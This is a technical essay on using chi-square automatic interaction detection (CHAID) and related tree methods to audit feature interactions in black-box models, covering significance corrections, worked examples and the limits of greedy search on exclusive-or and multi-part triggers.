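# Chi-square tree search (CHAID) as an audit of feature interactions in black-box models

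## What an interaction is, and what an audit for interactions has to decide

Chi-square automatic interaction detection (CHAID) is a statistical method for finding combinations of characteristics that are associated with differences in an outcome. Kass (1980) introduced it for categorical outcomes in *An Exploratory Technique for Investigating Large Quantities of Categorical Data*. The method divides a set of cases into groups by one characteristic, then divides each group again, using a chi-square test at every step to choose the characteristic. The result is a tree in which each group of cases is a node and each division of a node by the values of one characteristic is a split.

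Survey researchers were the first to use such trees. A similar need now exists in machine learning, where many models are black boxes that people can examine only by giving them inputs and reading their outputs. An outside auditor of a bank's credit model usually has to work this way. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, observe that the most popular methods of explaining such models score each input separately. Their example of what this misses is the phrase "not good", whose two words together make a film review negative. A tree of chi-square tests is one possible way to find such combinations.

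### Main effects and interactions

Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, illustrate the basic distinction with two small tables of outputs for two inputs, x₁ and x₂.

| | Additive: x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Change | Interaction: x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 130 | 60 |

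On the left, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 20 to the output whatever the value of x₁. On the right, one cell is 130 instead of 90, so the same step adds 60 in the last row. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, so that the output is no longer a sum of separate effects. The main effect of an input is the average change in the output due to that input alone. For x₂ it is 20 on the left and, if the three values of x₁ count equally, 33.3 on the right. No row on the right shows a change of 33.3, so the main effect alone is misleading there.

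To isolate the interaction, Gao and Sun subtract from each cell the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the overall mean. On the left this leaves zero everywhere. On the right it leaves 6.7 and −6.7 in each of the first two rows and −13.3 and 13.3 in the last. Altering one cell changed all six remainders, and lowering the bottom-left cell of the additive table from 70 to 30 would have produced the same ones. An interaction is therefore a property of the pair of inputs, and the remainders alone do not identify the altered cell.

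Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a model gives 10 and 20 in one row of a table and 30 and 60 in the next. Moving from left to right adds 10 in the first row and 30 in the second, which is an interaction. But it doubles the output in both rows, so the logarithms of the outputs are additive. An auditor therefore has to choose the scale before looking for interactions. Gao and Sun use the logarithm of a rate or of the odds.

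For larger sets of inputs, Tsang and colleagues give the usual definition. A function f contains an interaction among a set of inputs if f is not a sum of functions, one for each member of the set, that each leave out their own member. For a pair, having no interaction means that

f(x) = g(x without x₁) + h(x without x₂)

for some functions g and h. The order of an interaction is the number of inputs that take part in it, so a pair has order two.

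In the function x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), an example from *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ interact as a triple. There is no three-way interaction among x₁, x₂ and x₃, even though x₂ interacts with both of the others, because neither term contains all three.

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ interact as a triple, every pair of them also interacts. Suppose x₂ and x₃ did not. Then f would be the sum of one function without x₂ and one without x₃. Adding a zero function as the one without x₁ gives the three-part sum that rules out a three-way interaction. An auditor who finds no interacting pairs has therefore ruled out interacting triples too, provided the check on pairs tested f itself. In practice, a two-way table for a model with many inputs usually contains averages over the remaining inputs, and effects can cancel when averaged.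 If three independent inputs each take the values −1 and 1 equally often and the output is their product, the averaged table for every pair contains only zeros.

### The chi-square test

CHAID works with counts of cases. Suppose an auditor draws 200 loan applications at random, 100 from homeowners and 100 from tenants, and runs them through a lending model. The figures in parentheses are the counts expected if approval were independent of housing status. Each is the row total times the column total, divided by 200.

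| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 60 (52.5) | 40 (47.5) | 100 |
| Tenants | 45 (52.5) | 55 (47.5) | 100 |

Every cell differs from its expected count by 7.5. The chi-square statistic is the sum, over the cells, of the squared difference divided by the expected count. Each approval cell contributes 7.5²/52.5 = 1.07 and each refusal cell 7.5²/47.5 = 1.18, for a total of 4.51. The value to compare this with depends on the degrees of freedom, (rows − 1) × (columns − 1), which is 1 here. With one degree of freedom, chance alone produces a statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

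The null hypothesis is the statement that a test tries to reject, here "no association between housing and approval". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. For 4.51, it is 0.034. The American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), warns against the common reading of the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

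Rejecting the null hypothesis of "no association" shows that housing is related to the model's output, either on its own or through a correlated input, but showing an interaction would require rejecting a null hypothesis of "no interaction". CHAID addresses interactions indirectly, by repeating the association test inside each node, which lets the effect of an input differ between branches.

### How many candidates, and how many false findings

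A set of p inputs contains p(p − 1)/2 pairs and p(p − 1)(p − 2)/6 triples. The table gives these counts for models of three sizes, along with the number of false findings to expect if no interactions exist and the auditor tests each candidate at the 5% level.

| Inputs | Candidates | Expected false findings at 0.05 | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 pairs | 2.25 | 0.0011 |
| 50 | 1,225 pairs | 61 | 0.00004 |
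| 1,000 | 499,500 pairs | 24,975 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 | 166,167,000 triples | about 8.3 million | 0.0000000003 |

Even the smallest case is bad. If the 45 tests were independent, at least one would come out falsely significant in 90% of audits. The probability of at least one false finding among all the tests made is the family-wise error rate. The ordinary Bonferroni correction holds it at 5% by testing each of m hypotheses at 0.05/m, the threshold in the last column. It works because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, m × 0.05/m, however the tests depend on one another. An equivalent procedure multiplies each p-value by m and compares the product with 0.05; m is then the Bonferroni multiplier. The lending result would not survive even a multiplier of 2, since 2 × 0.034 is 0.068. (CHAID uses a multiplier of its own, which counts the ways of grouping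 an input's categories.)

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this protection is often stricter than necessary. They proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and rejects the null hypotheses for that p-value and all those before it. They applied it to 15 comparisons between two treatments for heart attack. Three differences meet Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. The fourth p-value, for the difference in deaths, is 0.0095, which passes the new procedure because it is below 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.013.

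When every null hypothesis is true, the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal, because any finding is false. When some null hypotheses are false, the two rates can differ. An auditor who intends to accuse a lender based on a single interaction has reason to control the family-wise error rate, while one who is listing interactions for closer study can accept a few false leads and control the false discovery rate instead. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but tests on pairs that share an input may well be dependent. Gao and Sun therefore use a stricter variant that allows for any dependence.

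The number of pairs can also skew which inputs a tree search splits on. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) describes CRUISE, a tree method that tests both single inputs and pairs of inputs at each node. Because there are many more pairs than single inputs, CRUISE tends to split on inputs identified by a pair test.

### What an auditor can do that a survey analyst cannot

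In *Problems in the Analysis of Survey Data, and a Proposal*, Morgan and Sonquist (1963) considered most problems of survey analysis reasonably well handled, except those caused by interactions. They proposed Automatic Interaction Detection, the splitting method from which CHAID descends. They were working with data that could not be extended once the interviews were over, so a survey might include few young widowed farmers, or none. CHAID can find no splits at all in a small data set. In *Classification and regression trees*, Loh (2011) applied six tree methods to data on 93 cars from the 1993 model year, leaving out the manufacturer's name, and CHAID was the only method that made no splits.

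An auditor with access to a model can construct the cases to test. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, point out that their measures of interaction need only the model's output at chosen points. The auditor is therefore more like an agricultural experimenter than a survey analyst. Tsang and colleagues trace the study of interactions back to John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert, who used factorial designs at the Rothamsted Experimental Station in the nineteenth century. A factorial design covers every combination of its inputs' categories, so the inputs are not correlated.

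Ten inputs with two values each have 1,024 combinations, which is a small job for most models. Fifty have about 10¹⁵, which is out of the question, but a check on pairs needs far fewer. For two such inputs, with everything else held still, the auditor computes

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0),

which is zero when the effect of one input does not depend on the other. In the last two rows of the opening example the same calculation gives 130 − 70 − 110 + 90 = 40 on the right and 0 on the left. One starting case, 50 single changes and 1,225 double changes, 1,276 queries in all, yield this difference for every pair of 50 inputs. They do so only around that starting case. The auditor has to repeat the exercise on others, as often as the budget allows, and a triple needs eight outputs where a pair needs four.

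An auditor can query a model on unrealistic inputs, such as a three-year-old with a mortgage, but an interaction found among such cases may never affect anyone. The model may also contain interactions that do not exist in the world it describes.

More queries also make it easier to reach significance. If the lending model approved the same proportions of 1,000 homeowners and 1,000 tenants, the statistic would be 45.1, and the p-value would remain near 0.00001 even after multiplication by 499,500. The larger sample is useful when the difference is 15 percentage points, but it can also make a difference of one point significant. If the model approves 51 people in one group of 100 and 50 in the other, the statistic is only 0.02. With 51,000 and 50,000 approvals in groups of 100,000, it is 20, and the p-value is below 0.00001. Wasserstein and Lazar point out that any effect, however tiny, can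 produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. An auditor who chooses the sample size therefore needs a minimum effect size as well as a significance level.

### Why anyone would try a tree

The direct alternative is to list the candidates and measure each one. *Function Trees* (2024) describes such a search over all sets of inputs up to a maximum size. For 1,000 inputs and sets of three, that means measuring the 166 million triples in the table above.

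A tree tests inputs one at a time. With 1,000 two-valued inputs and a tree that splits every node in two, the search makes 1,000 tests at the top, 999 in each of the two nodes below and 998 in each of the four below those, for a total of 6,990. Each path then contains three inputs that may act together. The tree is also easy to read, which Loh (2011) attributes to splitting on one variable at a time. Loh adds that a tree diagram works for any number of variables, while a plot of the same splits can show at most two.

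Two inputs can appear on the same path of a tree without interacting. A tree grown on the additive table at the start of this section could split on x₁ and then, in every branch, on x₂, even though the two do not interact. Friedman and Popescu make the same observation about rules taken from trees. Their model can contain an interaction among several inputs only if it has a rule involving all of them, but such a rule does not guarantee an interaction. The evidence for an interaction between x₁ and x₂ would be a difference in the size of x₂'s effect between branches.

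The tree needs fewer tests because it searches greedily, taking the best single split at each step without looking ahead. It can therefore miss an input whose effect appears only after a split on another input. Experiments are needed to determine whether the tree finds the interactions a model contains, and they are best run on models whose interactions are known in advance.

Whether the significance levels reported at the splits can be trusted is a separate question. CHAID chooses each split because it has the smallest p-value, and its later tests depend on its earlier choices, so the number of tests to correct for is much less obvious than 1,225. An auditor can also check this directly by running the search repeatedly on a model with no interactions. With the family-wise error rate set at 5%, the search should report any interactions in no more than 5% of the runs.

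## CHAID on 762 student records: how the search works and what its correction counts

*CHAID and Earlier supervised Tree Methods* (Ritschard, 2011) demonstrates CHAID on the records of 762 first-year students in Geneva. The outcome is whether a student passed the year, repeated it or had to leave. Before any correction, the input most strongly associated with the outcome is the type of secondary-school diploma, which has eight categories. It ranks third under Kass's correction and first under a correction published in 1991. The first split determines which cases every later test uses, so the choice of correction can change the whole tree.

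### From AID to CHAID

Morgan and Sonquist's Automatic Interaction Detection (AID) predicts a numerical outcome and always splits a node in two. As Loh describes it, AID tries every possible split on every input. An ordered input with n distinct values has n − 1 possible cut points. An unordered input with m categories can be divided into two sets in 2^(m−1) − 1 ways, or 127 for the eight types of diploma. AID chooses the split that most reduces the sum of squared deviations from the node means. It stops when the best reduction falls below a preset fraction of the sum of squares at the top of the tree.

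This rule favours inputs with many categories. The search tries one split on a yes/no input and 127 on the diploma, so if both are irrelevant, the diploma is more likely to have the better-scoring split by chance.

Kass built a significance test into the method, so CHAID splits on the most significant input instead of the one that explains the most variation. CHAID can also divide a node into more than two branches, and it has a "floating" input type for ordered categories with missing values.

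### The search, step by step

IBM (2021), in the algorithms guide for its SPSS Modeler software, sets out the steps. At each node the program does the following:

1. For each input, it compares the categories in pairs and finds the two that differ least in their outcomes, meaning the pair with the largest p-value. In an ordered input, only neighbouring categories are eligible.
2. If that p-value is above the merging threshold, it merges the two categories and goes back to step 1. Otherwise the merging of that input is finished.
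3. It tests the merged input against the outcome and multiplies the p-value by a Bonferroni multiplier.
4. It takes the input with the smallest adjusted p-value. If this is no larger than the splitting threshold, the node gets one branch for each merged category.
5. It repeats the process in every new node until no input passes or a limit on size or depth applies.

The user can also let the program split merged categories. With this option on, whenever a merger produces a group of three or more original categories, the program finds the best way to divide the group in two and makes that split if the difference is significant.

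CHAID first groups numerical inputs into bins. SPSS Modeler sorts the values and cuts them into ten bins of roughly equal size, or fewer if many cases share a value. According to TIBCO's *Basic Tree-Building Algorithm*, Statistica does much the same, then merges and splits in the order given above.

The eight types of diploma form 28 pairs. After the first merger there are seven categories and 21 pairs, then 15, 10 and 6. Five mergers leave three groups of diplomas, and the program has to test the three remaining pairs before it can stop. That makes 83 tests on pairs for this input alone, even if the program never reopens a group. The final table has three groups and three outcomes, and its p-value is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. (Ritschard prints two different raw p-values for the diploma, and only this one agrees with the adjusted figure.)

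The limits in step 5 vary between programs. IBM's SPSS Statistics manual gives a default of three levels below the top node. By default, the program also does not split a node with fewer than 100 cases or create one with fewer than 50, so 762 students can end up in at most 15 final nodes. The manual describes CHAID as choosing the input with the "strongest interaction" with the outcome. In the terms defined earlier, this is an association, because the test at each node involves only one input.

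### Kass's multipliers

CHAID forms its groups by looking at the outcomes, but an ordinary chi-square test assumes that the analyst fixed the groups beforehand. There are 966 ways to sort eight types of diploma into three groups, and some of those groupings would show a sizeable difference even if diplomas had nothing to do with passing. Kass corrects for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of ways the original c categories could have formed the final r groups. That number depends on the type of input.

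For an ordinal input, whose categories have a fixed order, a grouping is a choice of places to cut. Eight ordered categories have seven gaps between them, and three groups require two cuts, so there are 7 × 6/2 = 21 possibilities. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the multiplier is

B = C(c − 1, r − 1).

For a nominal input, which has no order, any categories may go together. If the three groups had labels, each of the eight categories could go to any of them, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 assignments. Some of these leave a group empty. Subtracting the 3 × 2⁸ = 768 that avoid a particular group removes the three assignments that use only one group twice, so 3 has to go back in. This leaves 5,796. The labels are arbitrary, and each grouping has appeared 3! = 6 times, so the answer is 5,796/6 = 966. In general,

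B = (1/r!) × Σ (−1)^i × C(r, i) × (r − i)^c, summed over i from 0 to r − 1.

A floating input has c − 1 ordered categories and one for missing values. The missing category may stand alone, in which case the ordered ones form r − 1 groups, or it may join any of r ordered groups. Adding the two cases gives

B = C(c − 2, r − 2) + r × C(c − 2, r − 1).

With eight categories, one of them for missing values, and three groups, this is 6 + 3 × 15 = 51. The table gives all three multipliers for an input that starts with eight categories.

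| Groups after merging | Ordinal | Floating | Nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 127 |
| 3 | 21 | 51 | 966 |
| 4 | 35 | 95 | 1,701 |
| 5 | 35 | 95 | 1,050 |
| 6 | 21 | 51 | 266 |
| 7 | 7 | 13 | 28 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correction can depend more on how a variable is entered than on the data. SPSS Statistics treats numbers as a continuous scale and text as nominal unless the user changes the setting. Diplomas entered as words would get a multiplier of 966 for three groups. If they were entered as codes from 1 to 8, the multiplier would be 21 because the program would merge only neighbouring codes.

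Each multiplier in the table is also calculated for a fixed number of groups, although the data determined that number. Eight nominal categories can form two or more groups in 4,139 ways, and a correction for all of them would use 4,139 as the multiplier. In the last row, where CHAID merges nothing, the multiplier is therefore 1, even though the program compared 28 pairs of categories and would have merged some of them had the outcomes been different.

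### The 1991 multiplier

Kass's nominal multiplier grows very fast with the number of categories. For an occupation field with 20 categories merged into four groups, the multiplier is about 45 billion, so a split at the 5% level requires a raw p-value below roughly 10⁻¹². The correction can therefore almost rule out splits on inputs with many categories, which AID favored too much.

In 1991, David Biggs, Barry de Ville and Ed Suen proposed a different search and a different count. Their version, now known as exhaustive CHAID, keeps merging categories until two groups are left, even if the remaining categories differ significantly. It then picks the stage with the smallest p-value of all the stages. According to IBM's guide, this fixes a weakness of the original, which can stop before it reaches the best split.

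The new multiplier is the number of mergers the search compares, plus one for the table before any merger. With eight nominal categories, the search compares 28 possible first mergers, then 21, 15, 10, 6 and finally 3 to go from three groups to two. These add up to 83, so the multiplier is 84. For an input with c categories, the general formula is c(c² − 1)/6 if the input is nominal and c(c − 1)/2 if it is ordinal, whatever the final number of groups. For the occupation field with 20 categories, the multiplier is 1,330 instead of 45 billion.

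The 1991 count is sometimes larger than Kass's multiplier. For eight nominal categories, the 1991 count is 84, and Kass's multiplier is smaller if seven or eight groups remain. For eight ordered categories that end up in two groups, Kass's multiplier is 7 and the 1991 count is 28.

The smaller count is also harder to justify as a guarantee, because the Bonferroni argument adds up the chances of error over a list of tests fixed in advance. Exhaustive CHAID's second set of mergers depends on its first, so different data could have led to different comparisons. The multiplier of 84 counts only the comparisons made on these data, which makes it an approximation. Kass's 966 covers every possible set of three groups, but it overcorrects when many of the groupings are nearly the same.

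### How the correction changes the tree

Kass's multiplier raises the diploma's p-value from 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, which puts it behind two inputs with larger raw p-values but smaller multipliers. The 1991 multiplier raises it only to 2.9 × 10⁻⁹, and the diploma is first again. The adjusted p-value is far below 0.05 in both cases, and would be even with a multiplier of 4,139, so the relationship between diplomas and the results is significant under either correction. But the two corrections produce different trees, and a reader who assumes the input at the top is the most important would draw a different conclusion from each.

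The same thing happens in the programming language R's built-in data on the people aboard the *Titanic*. *Chi-Squared Automatic Interaction Detection (CHAID)*, the introduction to an R package for the method, uses these data as its example. The tree predicts survival from sex, age (child or adult) and class, with the crew as a fourth class. It splits first by sex. 344 of the 470 women and girls survived, compared with 367 of the 1,731 men and boys.

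In the male node, 29 of 64 boys and 338 of 1,667 men survived, so splitting by age gives a chi-square statistic of 23.1 and a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The survival rates by class are 34% in first, 14% in second, 17% in third and 22% among the crew. Second and third class differ least, with a p-value of 0.31, so CHAID merges them. The other differences are significant, and splitting by the three remaining groups gives a p-value of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is smaller than the one for age. There are six ways to turn four categories into three groups, so the correction multiplies the p-value for class by 6. The result is 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is larger than the p-value for age. Age has only two values, so its p-value needs no correction. The published tree also splits the males by age first and then by class.

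The next split shows how little data a branch can rest on. Among the 64 boys, the tree separates third class, where 13 of 48 survived, from a group labelled "1st, 2nd, Crew", where all 16 survived. No child in the data belonged to the crew, so an auditor who took the label literally would report a survival rate for an empty category. The default limits in SPSS Statistics would have prevented this split because they require at least 100 cases in the node.

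### What the correction leaves out

All these multipliers count ways of grouping the categories of one input at one node. IBM's *CHAID Node*, a help page for SPSS Modeler, likewise says that the number of tests depends on a predictor's number of categories and measurement level. The correction therefore leaves out several other ways CHAID and its user can find something by chance.

The correction's most important omission is the number of inputs. A yes/no input has no categories to merge, so its multiplier is 1 under both formulas and CHAID does not correct its p-value. Suppose an auditor gives CHAID 50 yes/no inputs that are independent of one another and of the model's output. Each has a 5% chance of appearing significant at the top node. The chance that none does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so CHAID makes a false first split about 92% of the time. With 10 such inputs the chance of a false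 first split is 40%, and with 100 it is over 99%. Drawing more cases does not help, because each test still has a 5% chance of a false result.

The multiplier tends to overcorrect for nominal inputs with many categories, so they usually produce fewer false splits than this. But machine-learning models often receive such an input as a series of yes/no columns, one for each category. If the diploma were split into eight columns, CHAID would test each with a multiplier of 1, instead of the 966 it uses for the diploma as a single input, and would treat the eight tests as unrelated. If the tests were independent and the diploma irrelevant, the chance of a false split on at least one column would be about a third.

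The multiplier also does not depend on the number of nodes. After a false first split on one of the 50 irrelevant inputs, CHAID tests the other 49 in each of the two branches, and at least one is again likely to pass. With binary splits and the default depth of three levels, the tree can have up to seven splits. As long as the nodes stay large enough to test, an auditor should expect more than five, even though no input has any effect. Most paths in such a tree would contain three inputs, and the auditor could mistake each path for a combination that the model uses.

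Binning can also add tests that the correction doesn't count. If the program cuts age into ten bins and ends up with two groups, Kass's multiplier is 9, for the nine possible cut points. If an analyst tries several ages by hand and enters only "under 25", the multiplier is 1, because the correction doesn't count the other ages. It also doesn't count the extra searches when an analyst tries 5, 10 and 20 bins and keeps the most interesting tree.

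Besides changing the bins, the user can rerun the program with different thresholds for merging and splitting, a different minimum node size or depth, or another type of chi-square statistic. In SPSS Statistics, the user can also force a chosen input to the top of the tree. According to IBM's manual, if a small file gives a tree with no splits, "lowering the minimum values may produce more useful results". This is reasonable advice for exploring a data set, but the p-values in the second tree are not adjusted for the first. There is no simple formula for the right adjustment, because runs on the same data overlap.

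### What current software corrects for

None of the major programs clearly corrects for the number of inputs searched. Kass's method, as Loh summarises it, gives each input its own adjusted p-value and selects the smallest. SPSS Modeler compares that value directly with the splitting threshold, according to IBM's algorithms guide, and TIBCO describes the same comparison for Statistica. The R package maximises the significance of the chi-square statistic at each split, according to its introduction, which mentions no further correction for the number of inputs.

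SAS's *The HPSPLIT Procedure* is harder to interpret. SAS says that CHAID treats every possible split as a test and that the Bonferroni adjustment multiplies by m, the number of independent tests. SAS doesn't specify whether "every possible split" includes splits on other inputs. The adjustment applies only when the user requests it.

Two smaller products count differently. Q Research Software's *Include CHAID Options Settings and Details* warns that its correction is more conservative for exhaustive CHAID because that algorithm carries out many more tests. For the diploma, the published formulas give the opposite result, 84 for exhaustive CHAID against 966 for standard CHAID. Apteco's *Decision Tree* help page describes an adjustment for the use of "multiple dimensions", based on the number of splits under consideration at a node, which would include splits on the other inputs. However,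 the page says the program divides the p-value by this number, which would wrongly make every split look more significant. This may be a mistake in the description, but anyone relying on the feature should check it on random data.

Users can also switch off the correction CHAID does make. IBM says this raises the rate of false positives but makes real differences easier to find, and that it may be advisable for small samples. In *update to chaid on ssc*, a Statalist thread where Luchman answered questions about the Stata version of CHAID, one user posted a command that switched the correction off (the option "noadj") for about 500 cases and 18 inputs. If all 18 had been irrelevant, independent yes/no inputs, the chance of a false first split would have been 60%, with or without the option. But five were numerical inputs for the program to bin and six were ordered categories, and switching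 off the correction raises the chance of a false split on inputs like these.

SPSS Statistics can check a tree by cross-validation, with up to 25 folds, or by testing it on a separate sample. Both methods measure how well the whole tree predicts new cases, but neither gives an error rate for a particular split. A tree can predict well because of two real splits near the top even if the five below them are noise.

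### Einhorn's objection to AID

The dispute over chance findings in these trees is older than CHAID. In 1972 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn used simulations to show that AID can severely overfit its data, producing splits that reflect only chance. Loh cites Doyle, who pointed out in 1973 that if several inputs are highly correlated, the tree may contain only one of them, which can mislead readers about the importance of the rest. Bishop and colleagues objected in 1975 that AID did not account for sampling variability.

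James Morgan, one of AID's inventors, and Frank Andrews responded to Einhorn by defending AID as a method of exploration. They saw it as a way to find patterns worth studying, and the analyst should not mistake its output for a test result. Kass took a similar position, at least in the title of the 1980 paper, which calls CHAID "an exploratory technique".

CHAID's built-in significance tests did not settle Einhorn's objection, and on large samples AID's cruder stopping rule can even be better at avoiding false splits. With 50 irrelevant yes/no inputs again and a yes/no outcome, CHAID has a 92% chance of a false first split whether there are 100, 762 or 10,000 cases. If AID stops when the best split explains less than 1% of the variation, its chance depends on the sample size, because the share explained by a two-way split equals the chi-square statistic divided by the number of cases. With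 100 cases, a statistic of 1 is enough to pass, and AID will almost certainly make a false split. With 762 cases, the statistic must reach 7.62, and the chance of a false first split is about 25%. With 10,000 cases, it must reach 100, which practically never happens by chance.

AID's rule works here as a minimum effect size, so it will miss a real effect below 1% no matter how much data there is. The calculation also suggests why Einhorn and AID's defenders could both be partly right. The method finds patterns in noise on a small sample, but chance alone seldom explains much of the variation in a survey of several thousand people.

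The defence of AID as exploration is convincing when a survey analyst uses the tree to decide what to study next. But an auditor who reports the tree as evidence that a lender's model treats young tenants differently would have to test that claim on new cases.

### Conditional inference trees

In 2006, Torsten Hothorn, Kurt Hornik and Achim Zeileis published a more direct fix, conditional inference trees, which correct for the number of inputs at every node. The method first uses a permutation test to check each input for association with the outcome. The p-value is the share of shuffles of the outcomes among the cases that give an association at least as strong as the real one. The method then takes the input with the smallest p-value and adjusts that p-value for the number of inputs. If the result is below 5%, the program looks for the best way to divide that input's categories. Otherwise,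 the node does not split.

Separating the two decisions removes the need for Kass's multiplier. The test on the diploma would use all eight original categories, and the search for a good grouping would begin only after the input had passed that test. Loh lists the method among those with unbiased selection, meaning that if all inputs are irrelevant, each is equally likely to be picked, regardless of how many categories it has.

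With 50 inputs, a Bonferroni adjustment requires a p-value of 0.001 or lower for each. This reduces the chance of a false first split from 92% to just under 5%. If no input has any effect, the chance of a false split anywhere in the tree is the same, because the tree can't split further down unless it has split at the top.

The stricter threshold means that real effects need more evidence. For a yes/no input and a yes/no outcome, the chi-square statistic now has to exceed 10.8 instead of 3.84. The lending model from the earlier example gave 4.51 with 200 applications. At the same approval rates, an auditor would need about 480 applications to reach 10.8, compared with about 170 to reach 3.84. This is a minor drawback if the auditor can send the model another 300 applications.

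The correction still applies to one node at a time. Suppose a model has three real levels of structure, so the tree should stop at eight nodes. The program still tests each of the eight, with up to a 5% chance of a false split at each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false split can reach about 34%. Correcting for the number of nodes as well as the number of inputs would lower this. With 50 inputs and a limit of three levels of binary splits, there are at most seven nodes to test, and the threshold for each input becomes 0.05/350, or about 0.00014.

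The correction also doesn't account for hand-picked bins or repeated runs. If an auditor draws five separate samples from a model with no effects and grows a conditional inference tree on each, there is a 23% chance that at least one tree will split. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, the auditor has to choose the number of runs beforehand and divide the significance level among them.

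## Exclusive-or and joint triggers: interactions a greedy search misses or finds late

Correcting for the number of inputs and nodes makes false splits rarer, but the stricter thresholds also make a tree more likely to miss inputs that the model uses. The clearest example of such a miss is exclusive-or, the rule "exactly one of x₁ and x₂".

Suppose an auditor sends two models the same 400 queries, 100 for each combination of two on/off inputs. One model outputs yes only when exactly one input is on, and the other only when both are on.

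| x₁ | x₂ | Queries | Yes under "exactly one" | Yes under "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| on | off | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| on | on | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Under "exactly one", the model outputs yes for 100 of the 200 queries with x₁ on and 100 of the 200 with x₁ off. The chi-square statistic is therefore 0 for x₁, and it is also 0 for x₂, so CHAID finds no input to split on and stops at the top of the tree. Yet once x₁ is fixed, x₂ completely determines the output. Among the 200 queries with x₁ off, every expected count is 50 and every observed count differs from it by 50, so the chi-square for x₂ is 4 × 50²/50 = 200. It is also 200 among the queries with x₁ on, where the direction is reversed. Forcing a first split on x₁ would expose the rule, but an auditor would do that only if they already suspected x₁.

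Under "both", the model outputs yes for 100 of the 200 queries with x₁ on and for none of the others. The expected counts are 50 yes and 150 no in each row, so the statistic is 2 × 50²/50 + 2 × 50²/150 = 133. CHAID splits on x₁ (or on x₂, which ties with it). In the branch where that input is on, the remaining input has a statistic of 200. In the branch where it is off, the output is constant. This difference between the branches is the auditor's evidence that the two inputs interact.

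With randomly drawn queries, the statistic for x₁ under "exactly one" would vary by chance, just like that of an irrelevant input, so a tree that makes false splits might split on x₁ by luck. If the tree picks at random among 50 inputs, there is about an 8% chance that one of the first two splits on a path uses x₁ or x₂, which would reveal the other by the third level. With 1,000 inputs, the chance is 0.4%. A conditional inference tree, which corrects for the number of inputs, stops at the root about 95% of the time, which removes most of this small chance.

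The failure is harder to notice when other inputs have effects of their own, because the tree then splits and looks reasonable. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) proves that on one such data set, a tree that picks its first split by the immediate drop in misclassification chooses a noise input over both exclusive-or inputs. A search that looks two levels ahead can recover the rule. *MotherTree* (2026) uses similar tests, where the answer depends on the parity of several bits and each distractor is individually informative. With five parity bits and no distractors, CART, a standard greedy tree method, did better than trees trained by gradient descent. CART splits even when no split helps, and every input it could pick was relevant.

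### Triggers with many parts

"Both" is the smallest example of a joint trigger, an output that appears only when k particular inputs are all on. An auditor can look for a joint trigger in a text by using masks, which are versions of the text with some words removed. Suppose each mask keeps each word with probability ½, independently of the others.

The whole trigger survives in a share q = 1/2^k of the masks. In a two-by-two table, chi-square equals the number of cases n times the squared correlation between the two variables. Any one part of the trigger is on in half of all masks and in every mask where the trigger fires, so its covariance with the output is q − q/2 = q/2. The variances are ¼ for the part and q(1 − q) for the output. The squared correlation is therefore

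(q²/4) / (q(1 − q)/4) = q/(1 − q) = 1/(2^k − 1),

and the chi-square statistic for each part is about n/(2^k − 1). For two parts and 400 queries, this gives the 133 found above. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, give the same squared correlation.

The table shows how many masks it takes for the expected statistic to reach the threshold, which is 3.84 for a single test at the 5% level and 16.45 after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 inputs.

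| Parts in the trigger | Masks, one test | Masks, corrected for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 50 |
| 5 | 120 | 510 |
| 10 | 3,900 | 16,800 |
| 20 | 4.0 million | 17.2 million |

The statistic is roughly the number of times the trigger fires. If the trigger fires 16 times, each of its parts is on all 16 times. The probability of an irrelevant word being on every time is 1 in 65,536. The figures for one test are somewhat optimistic because they are based on only about four firings. An exact test needs six, which takes about 6,100 masks for a ten-part trigger.

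The number of masks needed depends far more on the order of the interaction than on the number of candidate inputs. Correcting for 1,000 inputs multiplies the number of masks by 4.3, about as much as adding two parts to the trigger. Correcting for a million inputs would raise the threshold only to 29.7.

Once a tree makes the first split, the rest are easier. Each split on a part of the trigger halves the cases but keeps all the firings in one branch. After j splits, the expected statistic for a remaining part is n/(2^k − 2^j), which is never smaller than at the first split. Limits on tree size can still stop the tree before it finds every part. With the SPSS default of three levels, the tree would show only three of the ten parts. Even without that limit, an audit with 16,800 masks would have only about 33 cases in the node for the tenth split, below the default minimum of 100.

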